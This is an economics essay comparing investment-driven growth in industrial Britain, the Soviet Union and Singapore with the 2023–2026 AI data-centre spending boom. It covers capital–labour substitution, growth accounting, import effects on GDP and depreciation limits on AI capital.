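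Robert Allen (2005), in *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income*, tries to explain why British output per worker rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated and the profit rate doubled. He argues that new techniques greatly increased the demand for capital. Because capital and labour were poor substitutes, the shortage of capital held wages down and pushed profits up. Owners of capital and land saved much more of their income than workers did, so high profits paid for the factories and railways that the new techniques needed. By the middle of the century capital had caught up with demand, and wages began to rise with productivity.

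In Allen's simulations, technical progress drives growth and investment is a necessary complement. This is close to Lewis's account of reinvested profits, except that technical progress starts the process. The profit rate is good evidence that technical progress came first. If extra saving had driven growth, capital would have become abundant and the profit rate would have fallen, but it did not.

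The size of the shift towards profits is less certain. Historians usually calculate profits as what remains of national income after wages and rents, so any error in estimating wages also affects the estimate of profits. More recent estimates show real wages rising by about 12% between 1770 and 1820, and output per worker by 16%. That gap is much smaller than Allen's account suggests, although these estimates cover earlier years. Bouscasse and colleagues explain the stagnant wages of the eighteenth century by rapid population growth on a fixed amount of land, without needing a shortage of capital. Allen also gives population growth a large role.

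If a shortage of savings limited British growth, government borrowing should have slowed it. Clark suggests that the debt from Britain's many wars between 1692 and 1815 may explain why private capital grew so little. That would support Allen's claim that Britain needed the savings, but it would not mean that they were the source of growth.

### Necessary, but how far a cause?

Saying that growth could not have happened without investment is different from saying that a change in investment set growth off, which is the sense of "cause" that matters to Lewis and Rostow. McCloskey accepts that capital was necessary, since even the inventor of a water-powered spinning machine needs some savings to build it. In an essay for the Foundation for Economic Education, she adds: "But so were a labor force and liquid water and the arrow of time."

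That understates the importance of investment. Unlike the arrow of time, the investment share changed during the Industrial Revolution, roughly tripling on two of the three estimates. In the Solow example, an economy that invested 4% of its output instead of 11.7% would end up with 42% less output per worker. Even with the same inventions, Britain would have been a good deal poorer in 1870 if it had not raised its saving.

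But a higher investment share cannot explain why growth continued. UK income per head rose another 6.3-fold between 1870 and 2001, on the figures McCloskey uses. For saving alone to produce that rise in the Solow example, Britain would have had to invest a share of its output forty times as large as in the 1860s, or about four times its total output.

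## Growth by investment in the Soviet Union and Singapore

Britain took almost a century to raise the share of its output that it invested from about 4% to 10%. The Soviet Union went from 8% in 1928 to over 20% by the mid-1930s, and Singapore from about 11% in the mid-1960s to more than 40% in the 1980s. The Soviet and Singaporean governments forced this rapid increase. Soviet planners decided how much steel and machinery went into making more steel and machinery, and Singapore made workers and employers pay part of every wage into a state savings fund. Both economies grew fast for decades, which makes them good tests of how far a country can grow by investing.

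### Soviet growth and its slowdown

When the first Five Year Plan began in 1928, the Soviet Union had little capital and a large rural population that added little to output, much like the economy in Lewis's model. *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001) uses simulations to work out how investment then rose. Planners raised the share of machinery and construction reinvested in the industries that produced them, from 7% in the 1920s to 23% in the mid-1930s. They also gave factories high output targets and the credit to meet them, so factories hired people a profit-seeking firm would have turned away.

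In a simulation without heavier reinvestment, output targets with easy credit, or collectivisation, the Soviet capital stock outside farming grows from 136 billion roubles in 1928 to 163 billion in 1939. Heavier reinvestment raises the 1939 figure to 259 billion, and adding output targets with easy credit raises it to 318 billion. Adding collectivisation, which forced peasants into collective farms, brings it to 344 billion, almost exactly the actual figure. Collectivisation, which led to a famine that killed millions of people, therefore added only about 8% to the capital stock.

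Between 1928 and 1970, in Allen's judgement, the Soviet Union was arguably the second most successful economy in the world after Japan. Then growth faded. Gross national product (GNP) grew by 5.7% a year in the 1950s, 5.2% in the 1960s, 3.7% in the early 1970s, 2.6% in the late 1970s and 2.0% in the early 1980s. Per worker, the pattern was similar:

| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Capital per worker, growth per year | Capital–output ratio, growth per year | Investment as a share of GNP |
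|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–39 | 2.9% | 5.7% | 2.8% | 8% to over 20% |
| 1950s | 5.8% | 7.4% | 1.6% | 14% to 24% |
| 1960s | 3.0% | 5.4% | 2.4% | 24% to 28% |
| 1970s | 2.1% | 5.0% | 2.9% | 28% to 33% |
| 1980–87 | 1.4% | 4.0% | 2.6% | about 35% |

The growth rates are estimates by the economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, reprinted in Popov's *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* (2006). The investment shares from 1950 to 1980 are at 1970 prices. Those for the 1930s and 1980s come from Allen, in whose own series the share is already 22% in 1950.

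Soviet growth statistics are unreliable. *Russia and the Soviet Union Then and Now* (Fischer, 1994) compares three estimates of growth from 1928 to 1985. The official estimate is 8.8% a year, the standard Western one is 4.3%, and one by the Russian economist Grigory Khanin is 3.3%. But all three show growth falling by more than half between the 1950s and the early 1980s, so the slowdown is not in doubt.

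The rising capital–output ratio explains why planners had to keep investing more. Capital's annual growth rate is the share of output invested divided by the capital–output ratio, minus the depreciation rate. When capital is worth two years' output, investing 30% of output adds 15% to the stock before depreciation, but when it is worth four years' output, investing the same share adds only 7.5%. Based on the growth rates in the table, the Soviet ratio doubled between 1950 and 1980. In another data set that Fischer cites, it rose by 175%. Ofer, in *Soviet Economic Growth*, calls this an exhaustible way to grow. Consumption could not keep falling as a share of GNP for long, nor could the share of working-age people in the labour force keep rising. Consumption fell from 73% of GNP in 1928 to 55% in 1980, and by then nearly 87% of working-age people had jobs or were looking for one, compared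 with 71% in the United States.

### How a low elasticity of substitution slows growth

The usual growth accounts assume a Cobb–Douglas function, in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1. On that assumption the Soviet slowdown seems to come from faltering technical progress, because TFP growth falls from 2.8% a year in the 1950s to slightly below zero in the 1980s. In 1970 the economist Martin Weitzman instead estimated the elasticity from data on Soviet industry and found that it was only about 0.4. By his estimates, technical progress had continued at about 2% a year, and growth had slowed because the country had too many machines for its workers.

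The elasticity matters because it determines how quickly returns fall. With an elasticity of 1, each 1% rise in capital per worker lowers the return on capital by 1% relative to wages. With 0.4, it lowers it by 2.5%. Take two economies that start with one unit of capital and one unit of output per worker, and in which half of income goes to the owners of capital. Technique never changes. In the first economy the elasticity is 1, and output per worker is

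y = k^(1/2)

In the second it is 0.4, and

y = (½·k^(−1.5) + ½)^(−1/1.5)

Now let capital per worker keep doubling:

| Capital per worker | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 0.4 | Marginal product of capital, elasticity 1 | Marginal product of capital, elasticity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.30 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
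| 8 | 2.83 | 1.54 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 1.57 | 0.13 | 0.002 |

At an elasticity of substitution of 1, every doubling of capital per worker adds 41% to output per worker. At 0.4, the first doubling adds 30%, the next 13%, then 5% and 2%. Output per worker never passes 1.59 times its starting level, however much capital accumulates, because labour limits production. Keeping capital growing at the same rate also takes a rising share of output. If capital per worker grows by 5% a year and another 5% wears out, both economies need to invest 10% of output at the start. After three doublings, which take about 43 years, the economy with an elasticity of 1 has to invest 28% and the one with 0.4 has to invest 52%.

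Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, applied the same idea to the whole economy with data up to 1987. They found roughly constant TFP growth and a low elasticity, close to Weitzman's. Their growth rates allow a simple check on how steeply returns must have fallen. Subtracting TFP growth from the growth of output per worker leaves the contribution of capital, and dividing that by the growth of capital per worker gives the effect of 1% more capital:

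| Period | TFP growth, elasticity 1 | TFP growth, elasticity 0.4 | Extra output from 1% more capital per worker, elasticity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 2.8% | 1.1% | 0.64% |
| 1960s | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.35% |
| 1970s | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.18% |
| 1980–87 | −0.2% | 1.1% | 0.08% |

With an elasticity of 1, the last column would be 0.4% throughout. Capital per worker was still growing by 4% a year in the 1980s, but if the elasticity was low, this added only about 0.3% a year to output.

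After allowing for investment and education, Easterly and Fischer found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world. Yet the Soviet capital–output ratio had risen no faster than in Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, which all kept growing. They concluded that the Soviet Union differed because capital was a poor substitute for labour there, and warned that other countries relying on investment could eventually stagnate too.

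### Can the data tell the two readings apart?

The low-elasticity reading implies that capital was extraordinarily productive just after the war. In Weitzman's later estimates, capital's share of industrial income would have been 80% in 1950 and 27% in 1978. The economist Abram Bergson calculated that such estimates imply a return on capital of between 38 and 199% in 1950, depending on the version, and 6% by 1969. The low end of the 1950 range is believable for a ruined country short of machines, but the high end is not.

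A mistake in the 1995 estimates further weakened the case. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in Easterly and Fischer's equation. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, explains that the equation let the level of technique jump at the start of each decade, when only its growth rate should have changed. Beare's correction raised the elasticity from 0.37 to 0.75, and in the corrected estimates technical progress fell from 2.9% a year in the 1950s to −0.14% in the 1980s. The correction also made the estimates far less precise. According to Simon, in *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, Beare thinks the data provide almost no information about the elasticity.

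In *Reply to Brendan Beare*, Easterly and Fischer (2008) accepted the criticism but still found a low elasticity with a modified model. Saul notes that technical progress also declines strongly in this model, so it no longer supports the claim that technique kept improving at a steady pace. When Saul replaced the output and labour figures with those from a newer data set, the elasticity was 0.69.

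Because Soviet capital outgrew labour in every decade, it is hard to tell whether steeply falling returns to capital or weaker technical progress slowed output growth. Both explanations fit the data almost equally well, and Weitzman himself accepted in 1983 that statistics alone could not settle the matter. The data do rule out the view that growth slowed only because people stopped saving, since the investment share was higher than ever.

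### Wasted investment

Allen put Weitzman's elasticity of 0.403 into a Solow model with the actual Soviet investment rates, and the model reproduced Soviet history closely, with simulated GDP per head within 10% of the real figure in 1989. But he thinks the low elasticity is an illusion. Economists who estimate it assume that producers choose the cheapest mix of capital and labour. If planners instead invest in projects that yield little, capital rises while output stands still, and the statistics look as they would under steeply diminishing returns.

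Allen's main evidence is a comparison with Japan. In 1950, income per head was $2,834 in the Soviet Union and $1,873 in Japan, in 1991 dollars. By 1989, the Soviet Union was investing 35% of its output and Japan 38%. Soviet income per head had reached $7,078 and Japanese income per head $17,757, although Japan had almost twice as much capital per head and should have run into diminishing returns sooner. Japan's elasticity of substitution between capital and labor appears to have been about 1 or higher. Allen asks why the same kinds of machines would be so much worse at replacing workers in the Soviet Union than in Japan.

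He finds the answer in individual industries. Eight large steelworks that the Soviets built on new sites in the 1960s and 1970s produced five eighths of the growth in steel output between 1960 and 1980. Planners then turned to re-equipping old, cramped works, where extra capacity cost 55% more, according to the planning agency's own studies. Between 1975 and 1985, capital in iron and steel grew by 55%, employment by 9% and output by only 10%. In electricity generation, which relied less on rebuilding old plants, capital grew only slightly faster than output.

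Much of the rest of the money went to Siberia. As the mines and oil fields of European Russia ran down, the government insisted on replacing them with new ones inside the country at any cost. Capital in coal mining grew by 62% over ten years and employment by a quarter, but output grew by only 4%. In oil, capital grew 2.4-fold and output by about a fifth. (Allen's text gives a fall in oil output, but his productivity figure is consistent only with a rise.) Japan, by contrast, had hardly any minerals, so it bought them wherever they were cheapest.

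Allen also blames the arms race, which moved scientists and engineers from civilian to military work. He calculates that if this shift caused the whole fall in productivity growth, from 1.5% a year in the 1960s to −0.5% in the early 1980s, it would explain over half of the slowdown.

Allen's argument does not rule out diminishing returns as completely as he suggests. Digging deeper for poorer ore is a standard case of diminishing returns, with ore instead of labour as the scarce input. Self-sufficiency made this limit much tighter than it needed to be. Labour was scarce too. The share of main-shift jobs that factories could not fill rose from 1% in 1960 to 12.2% in 1985, so some new machines stood idle. A market economy would probably have built fewer machines, or machines that needed fewer people. Ofer reports that some specialists see the lack of labour-saving inventions as the real failure.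 On that view, the low elasticity was real but resulted from poor research and planning, which makes Weitzman's explanation and Allen's partly compatible.

Popov seems to contradict Allen by arguing that planners put too little money into renewing old factories. Taking out a worn-out machine stopped production and put the year's target at risk, so planners preferred to add new capacity. Soviet industry scrapped only 2 to 3% of its capital a year in the 1980s, while American manufacturers scrapped 4 to 5%. The share of equipment more than 20 years old rose from 8% in 1970 to 14% in 1989. In his account, central planning does well for about 30 years, until the first wave of machines wears out.

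The two findings are consistent if "reconstruction" seldom meant replacing old equipment. Russian plants that received money for it in the early 1970s ended up with 18% more workers, which suggests that managers kept their old machines and people and added new ones. Capital measured at cost therefore grew, but what it could produce rose little.

### Young's comparison of Singapore and Hong Kong

The economist Alwyn Young compared Singapore and Hong Kong in *A Tale of Two Cities* (1992). Both were trading ports under British rule, with mostly Chinese immigrant populations and hardly any farmland, and both grew very fast from the 1960s. Hong Kong invested about a fifth of its output throughout. Singapore came to invest twice that share but did not grow much faster. Young found that rising TFP accounted for a substantial part of growth in Hong Kong and almost none in Singapore. He suggested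 that Singapore's government had pushed firms into new industries so quickly that workers never had time to become good at the old ones.

In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), Young refined the estimates and added South Korea and Taiwan. He counted workers with more schooling as more labour, and gave more weight to types of capital that earn more:

| Growth per year | Hong Kong, 1966–91 | Singapore, 1966–90 |
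|---|---|---|
| Output | 7.3% | 8.7% |
| Capital | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Labour, adjusted for schooling | 3.2% | 5.7% |
| Labour's share of income | 63% | 51% |
| TFP | 2.3% | 0.2% |

For Singapore, capital contributes 0.49 × 11.5, or 5.6 percentage points, and labour 0.51 × 5.7, or 2.9 points. Together they account for all but 0.2 points of growth. The correction used for Britain, which counts the investment that better technique attracts as part of technique's contribution, raises that contribution only to 0.3 or 0.4 points.

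These figures also show why investment could take Singapore so far. In the Solow model with a capital exponent of one third, raising the investment share from 11 to 40% eventually raises output per worker by about 90%. With an exponent of 0.49, Singapore's capital share, the same change multiplies output per worker by almost 3.5. Singapore's actual output per worker rose about 2.7-fold between 1966 and 1990, so saving and schooling could have produced all of the increase. But this would be a level effect, and growth would end as the economy approached its new steady state.

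Paul Krugman drew this conclusion for a wide audience in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), where he compared Singapore with the Soviet Union. The employed share of Singapore's population had risen from 27 to 51% and could not double again. More than half of workers had no formal education in 1966, while two thirds had finished secondary school by 1990. Investment had quadrupled and could not do so again either. Popov summarises the argument as predicting that East Asian growth would end the way Soviet growth had. Krugman himself made the milder forecast that growth would slow a great deal.

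His point about employment is the strongest, since it doesn't depend on a production function. The rise in the employed share of the population added about 2.6 percentage points a year to Singapore's growth in output per head, which was nearly 7%. That contribution had to stop, whatever happened to productivity, because the share could not rise forever.

### Hsieh's estimate from wages and returns

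Chang-Tai Hsieh, another economist, approached the question from the other side, most fully in an article of 2002. Everything an economy produces becomes somebody's income, so output equals the return on capital times the amount of capital, plus the wage times the amount of labour:

Y = r·K + w·L

If technique never improves, then wages can rise only if the return on capital falls. If both rise, or one rises while the other holds steady, the economy must be getting more out of its inputs. TFP growth can therefore also be calculated from prices:

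growth of TFP = capital's share × growth of r + labour's share × growth of w

If the statistics are consistent, this gives exactly the same answer as Young's method. Young's figures imply that Singapore's capital–output ratio rose by 2.8% a year while capital's share of income stayed at about a half. The return on capital must therefore have fallen by 2.8% a year, which would have halved it by 1990. Young's figures also imply that the wage for a given level of schooling rose by 3.0% a year. The formula gives 0.49 × (−2.8) + 0.51 × 3.0, which is again about 0.2%.

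Hsieh used market measures such as bank lending rates and company earnings, and found that the return on capital in Singapore had stayed roughly constant instead of falling. With a constant return and the same growth in wages, TFP growth would be about 1.5% a year. Using Hsieh's own wage data and time period, TFP growth was more than two percentage points above the estimate from quantities. The two methods agreed for Hong Kong and South Korea, which suggests that the discrepancy comes more from Singapore's data than from either method.

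One of the sets of figures must be wrong or measure something different. If the capital–output ratio had doubled and the return had stayed the same, capital's share of income would also have doubled, but the national accounts show no such doubling. Hsieh suspected that these accounts exaggerate investment. He checked whether taxes, subsidies, changing risk or controls on finance could explain the gap, and concluded that they could not. Young had rejected an early version of Hsieh's calculations in a 1998 comment.

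John Fernald and Brent Neiman (2011) suggested a way to reconcile the two. Singapore's government gave some firms cheap capital and tax privileges, and some also earned monopoly profits. National accounts count those profits as income from capital, but bank lending rates do not include them. If those profits shrank relative to the growing capital stock, the average return on capital would fall while lending rates stayed the same, and neither simple method would measure technical progress correctly.

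Singapore's openness makes the steady market return on borrowed money less surprising. Foreign companies did much of the investing, and they could build their next factory elsewhere if that was more profitable. The steady return is therefore good evidence that these companies still found profitable uses for new capital. It is weaker evidence about housing, public works and state-linked companies, which the government financed partly from compulsory savings.

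### Singapore since 1990

Both economies grew a lot by investing while they were catching up, so the disagreement is about what happened afterwards. Singapore's growth did slow, as Krugman expected, from an average of about 7% a year in the 1990s to a little under 4% in the 2010s. But in World Bank figures, its real GDP per head has more than doubled since 1994, growing nearly 3% a year, and at market exchange rates it is now higher than in the United States.

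Singapore continued to get richer even as its investment share fell from well over a third of output in the mid-1990s to about a quarter. In the Solow model without technical progress, an economy that cuts its saving rate near its steady state becomes poorer, so better technique or more skill must have contributed a good deal to Singapore's growth. The headline figures somewhat overstate its gains, because part of GDP is profit that foreign companies earn or report there, and because large numbers of foreign workers raised the share of the population that works, as the population grew from about three million in 1990 to about six million.

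Singapore's later growth shows that TFP growth near zero during an investment boom need not mean that stagnation will follow. It does not prove that Hsieh was right about the years before 1990, since a country can begin to use capital better after it has accumulated a lot. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1, Soviet TFP grew 0.1% a year in the 1970s, almost the same rate as Young found for Singapore.

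The Soviet Union also had more foreign techniques left to copy. Fischer points out that its productivity stalled far below that of the richest countries, while its people were well educated and it did a lot of research. Ofer puts Soviet GNP per head at about half the American level in 1975, and the country had not lastingly narrowed that gap by the mid-1980s. Singapore got foreign techniques along with foreign factories, from companies that lost money if a factory failed, whereas a Soviet ministry that spent money on an exhausted coalfield could expect more the following year.

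## The data-centre building boom of 2023 to 2026

Private companies are driving the present boom in AI investment. Most of the money goes into data centres, buildings full of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A few large firms do most of the spending and publish their accounts, so the size of this boom is better known than the size of Soviet investment.

### Spending by the five largest firms

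Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, added up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| Year | Spending by the five firms | As a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
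| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The 2026 forecast, made in June, already looks low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October the first four firms alone expected to spend $720–740 billion, and Oracle would bring the total to about $800 billion. *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (Understanding AI, 2026) puts the five firms' third-quarter spending at $230 billion, almost as much as they spent in all of 2024. The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP.

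These shares are only a rough measure of AI investment in the United States, because some of the money goes abroad and some has little to do with AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note, that servers and networking gear made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. But the totals also leave out smaller firms and many leased buildings. The research group Epoch AI counts data-centre construction, servers and networking within the country. Its *AI data centers* puts this spending at 1.4% of GDP for early 2026, double the earlier 0.7%.

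The boom has not clearly raised the share of output that Americans invest. Total private fixed investment was about 18% of GDP in both 2022 and 2024, according to Wachter and Wachter. In the third quarter of 2026, housing investment fell while investment in computers rose steeply. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes the fall to data centres squeezing out home building. The United States has partly moved investment from one kind of capital to another, whereas the Soviet Union and Singapore invested more in every kind.

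Computing power has grown faster than spending. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. By May 2026 the world had the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, a model introduced in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

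### What building adds to GDP

Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

GDP includes spending on a new data centre as investment during construction, even if nobody ever uses the building. Statisticians subtract imports because the other items in GDP already include them. Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, explained this to ColoradoBiz with the example of a Chinese sofa that an American shop buys for $500 and sells for $1,000. Only the $500 difference adds to US GDP. If foreign factories supply $80 of a $100 server, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $80, and GDP rises by $20.

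This makes a large difference to AI's contribution to growth. Soto and colleagues estimate that in the last quarter of 2025, AI-related investment added about 0.75 percentage points to annual growth before imports, but imported equipment took away 0.61, leaving 0.14 (reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). In the next quarter the net contribution was about 0.73 points, out of total growth of 2.1%. The contribution varies this much because firms often import equipment in bursts.

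US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Analysts cited in Kommersant's *AI equipment imports cut US GDP growth by 1.5 points* (2026) estimated that AI imports subtracted about 1.5 points from growth, partly because firms were hurrying to buy before a new tariff. Menzie Chinn calculated in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that imports of computers and chips roughly offset investment in computers and software. He left out data-centre construction, which is mostly domestic work, so AI's full contribution was probably positive. But most of that quarter's growth must have come from elsewhere, chiefly consumer spending.

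Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. By Understanding AI's figures, the five firms' spending rose from 1.33% of GDP in 2025 to 2.3% in the first nine months of 2026, an increase of about one percentage point of GDP before subtracting imports. If they spent the same amount in 2027, they would add nothing further to growth, and if they spent less, they would reduce it.

A gain in productivity, by contrast, lets people produce more in every later year with the same work and equipment. Soto and colleagues looked for such a gain by comparing industries. Output per hour had grown faster in those most exposed to AI, such as finance and information, but the differences between industries had changed little over time. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in which just under 70% of firms used AI and 89% saw no effect on productivity.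 The economist Erik Brynjolfsson replies that firms first have to reorganise their work, which takes time and raises output only later. He notes that US productivity growth in 2025 was well above its average for the previous decade. That could be an early sign of a gain from AI, though output per hour can also rise because workers have more equipment.

### Did AI make up 92% of growth?

Wells also repeats a widely quoted claim that AI investment accounted for nearly 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. The figure comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who measured all investment in information-processing equipment and software, including office laptops and payroll programs, and did not subtract imports.

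These categories' share of growth was also high because growth was low. They contributed about 1.5 percentage points when the economy was growing at an annual rate of only about 1.6%. The same contribution would have been about a third of the 4.3% growth in the third quarter of 2026.

Comparing spending with its earlier trend gives a much smaller figure. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimates that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was 0.2–0.3% larger than if spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment had kept to its pre-boom trend. The economy grew by about 0.8% in the first half of 2025, so even if the whole AI effect had come in those six months, it would have made up between a quarter and three eighths of growth. The estimate leaves out software, and The Overshoot suspects that official data miss some of the five firms' spending. Correcting for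 the missing spending would raise the upper limit to about half, still far below 92%.

The choice of definition matters in later figures too. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, found that technology investment accounted for 50.2% of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, or 44% if he counted only computers and software. He did not subtract imports from either figure.

### How much capital $700 billion a year can sustain

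Chips become obsolete much faster than factories or canals. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses 25% of its value each year, in line with a four-year useful life for servers, compared with 7% for other capital. As in the Solow model, the stock stops growing when replacement takes up all of investment:

stock = yearly investment / depreciation rate = $700 billion / 0.25 = $2.8 trillion

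At 7% depreciation the same spending would sustain $10 trillion. Applying the 25% rate to the five firms' past spending gives a stock of about $900 billion at the end of 2025. If they then spent $700 billion every year, it would grow like this:

| Year | Spending | Replacement | Net addition | Stock at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $700 billion | $224 billion | $476 billion | $1.37 trillion |
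| 2028 | $700 billion | $432 billion | $268 billion | $2.00 trillion |
| 2030 | $700 billion | $549 billion | $151 billion | $2.35 trillion |
| 2035 | $700 billion | $664 billion | $36 billion | $2.69 trillion |

By 2030 almost four fifths of the spending would only replace old equipment, as most medieval seed replaced the previous year's seed. GDP would still include all $700 billion, because it does not subtract depreciation.

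The calculation assumes all the money goes into chips, but buildings and power connections last much longer. If a third of the spending went into structures that depreciate at 5% a year, the stock would reach $6.5 trillion, but only after many decades. Chips would make up only $1.9 trillion of it, so the limit on computing equipment would be lower than the table shows.

Higher spending would raise the limit on the value of the stock. The estimated $1,090 billion for 2027, if repeated every year, would sustain a stock worth about $4.4 trillion. But spending cannot keep rising as a share of GDP, so the value of the stock cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely.

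### Cheaper computing

The limit applies to the dollar value of the chips, but not to their computing power. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI figures reported in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. At that rate, constant spending would buy 49% more computing power each year, and almost five times as much after four years. The total computing power in use would eventually grow by 49% a year too, even though the chips' total dollar value had stopped growing.

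If the computing power of the chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, and a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold a year. When spending levels off, if chips keep improving at the same rate, growth in the computing power sold would fall from 150% a year to about 49%.

Chip performance may not keep improving at the same pace. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 chip has eight times the capacity of the earlier H200 for running AI agents, but that the VR200 will have only 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and Epoch AI expects slower growth. Prices can also rise. Wells reports that consumer memory chip prices rose by over 170% in a year as AI firms outbid other buyers, so some of the extra spending has gone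 on higher prices.

Falling chip prices reduce the value of chips that people already own. If performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, the price of a given amount of computing falls by a third each year. A chip that never breaks would still lose a third of its value each year, more than the 25% that Wachter and Wachter assume. An investor who wants a 15% return on such a chip must earn about 48% of its price in the first year.

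Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, describe AI as a technology whose efficiency gains require continuous investment in new equipment. Britain faced the same problem of technique built into machines, but at a much slower pace. Falling returns to computing are therefore different from falling returns to investment. The value of an extra unit of computing can fall by a third every year without reducing the return on a dollar of new investment, because each year that dollar buys 49% more computing. Returns on investment fall only if the value of computing drops faster than its price.

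### The profits that would justify the spending

Wachter and Wachter infer from the firms' spending how much they must expect to earn. A firm that maximises profit buys capital until the last unit earns just enough to cover its required return and depreciation. For AI capital they put these at 15% and 25% a year, so each dollar of chips has to bring in 40 cents a year after wages and other running costs. Ordinary capital, at 5% and 7%, has to bring in only 12 cents. At the AI rate, a stock of $2.8 trillion would have to earn $1.1 trillion a year, about 3.5% of US GDP, though some of that could come from customers abroad.

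Their model gives the AI sector a Cobb–Douglas production function with a capital exponent of one third. The amount of capital worth owning then rises in proportion to the sector's productivity. The calculation goes as follows:

1. In 2022 the firms spent $155 billion. If this only replaced old equipment, they owned $155 billion / 0.25, or $620 billion.
2. Between 2024 and 2027 they will have spent $2,452 billion, including the forecasts.
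3. If they jumped straight to a larger stock and then replaced what wore out, that sum would pay for a stock 2.7 times as large.
4. To make this larger stock worth owning, productivity in the AI sector must also have risen about 2.7-fold.

The productivity rise here would nearly double the sector's output with the same capital. The figure of 2.7 is probably too low under the model's own assumptions, because most of the spending comes late in the period. Calculated year by year, the stock would be 3.5 times as large by the end of 2027. If half of the 2022 spending was unrelated to AI and that part stayed constant, the first method would give 4.4.

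Because the AI sector was only about 3% of the economy, a 2.7-fold rise adds 5.4% to GDP by 2030 if no further jump in productivity follows. The firms' investment would then fall to $441 billion a year, only enough to replace existing capital. The drop from the 2027 estimate would equal about 2% of GDP, although some of it would fall on foreign suppliers. The paper's larger growth forecasts, of up to 58% by 2030, depend mainly on an assumed 50% chance of another productivity jump in each of two years.

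As Wachter and Wachter acknowledge, the method cannot test whether returns are falling, because it assumes that the firms are right. Managers may be too optimistic, as they were about fibre-optic cables in the late 1990s, or each firm may be building for a market that only one of them can win. The paper therefore gives a good estimate of how much AI must improve to justify the spending, but much weaker evidence that it will.

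### Tests from income shares and rental prices

In a preliminary draft, *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) propose two measures that could show how far AI is spreading through the economy. One is the share of income that goes to owners of AI capital. The other is the rental price of AI capital, the yearly cost of using one unit of it.

The two are connected by the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labour, σ:

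income of AI capital / income of labour = constant × (wage / rental price)^(σ − 1)

Suppose the rental price halves while wages stay the same. If σ is 1.5, the ratio of AI capital's income to labour's rises by 41%, because firms buy so much more computing that they spend more on it. If σ is 0.5, the ratio falls by 29%, because firms have few uses for the extra computing. A fall in AI capital's share of income would therefore be a warning sign like the one in the Soviet debate. A fall in the rental price alone would not be a clear warning, because either better chips or a glut of computing could cause it.

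Both measures are hard to obtain. When a company rents AI through the cloud, national accounts often treat the cost as a purchase of services, so the capital does not appear in that company's accounts. Official price indexes miss much of the improvement in quality. A few leading developers also dominate the data, so AI capital's share can rise because these firms earn more, even if AI is not replacing labour elsewhere. Bontadini and colleagues' trial price index suggests that AI will spread widely, but their estimates of substitution are more cautious and are consistent with an economy in which firms have not yet reorganised and weak links still limit output.

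Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 broader indicators of whether AI is transforming growth. For each, the researchers simulate the range of values they would expect from the data up to 2019. A recent value above 95% of the simulated ones counts as strong evidence, and one above 80% as mild evidence. In the reading of 1 July 2026 they saw "no decisive evidence of transformation":

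| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

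The two strong results are weaker than they look, because both indicators were already rising before the AI boom and the method counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Information equipment's share of all equipment has only returned to its level of the early 2000s. None of the growth and productivity measures, which matter most for this question, had moved outside its usual range.

### Early evidence on returns

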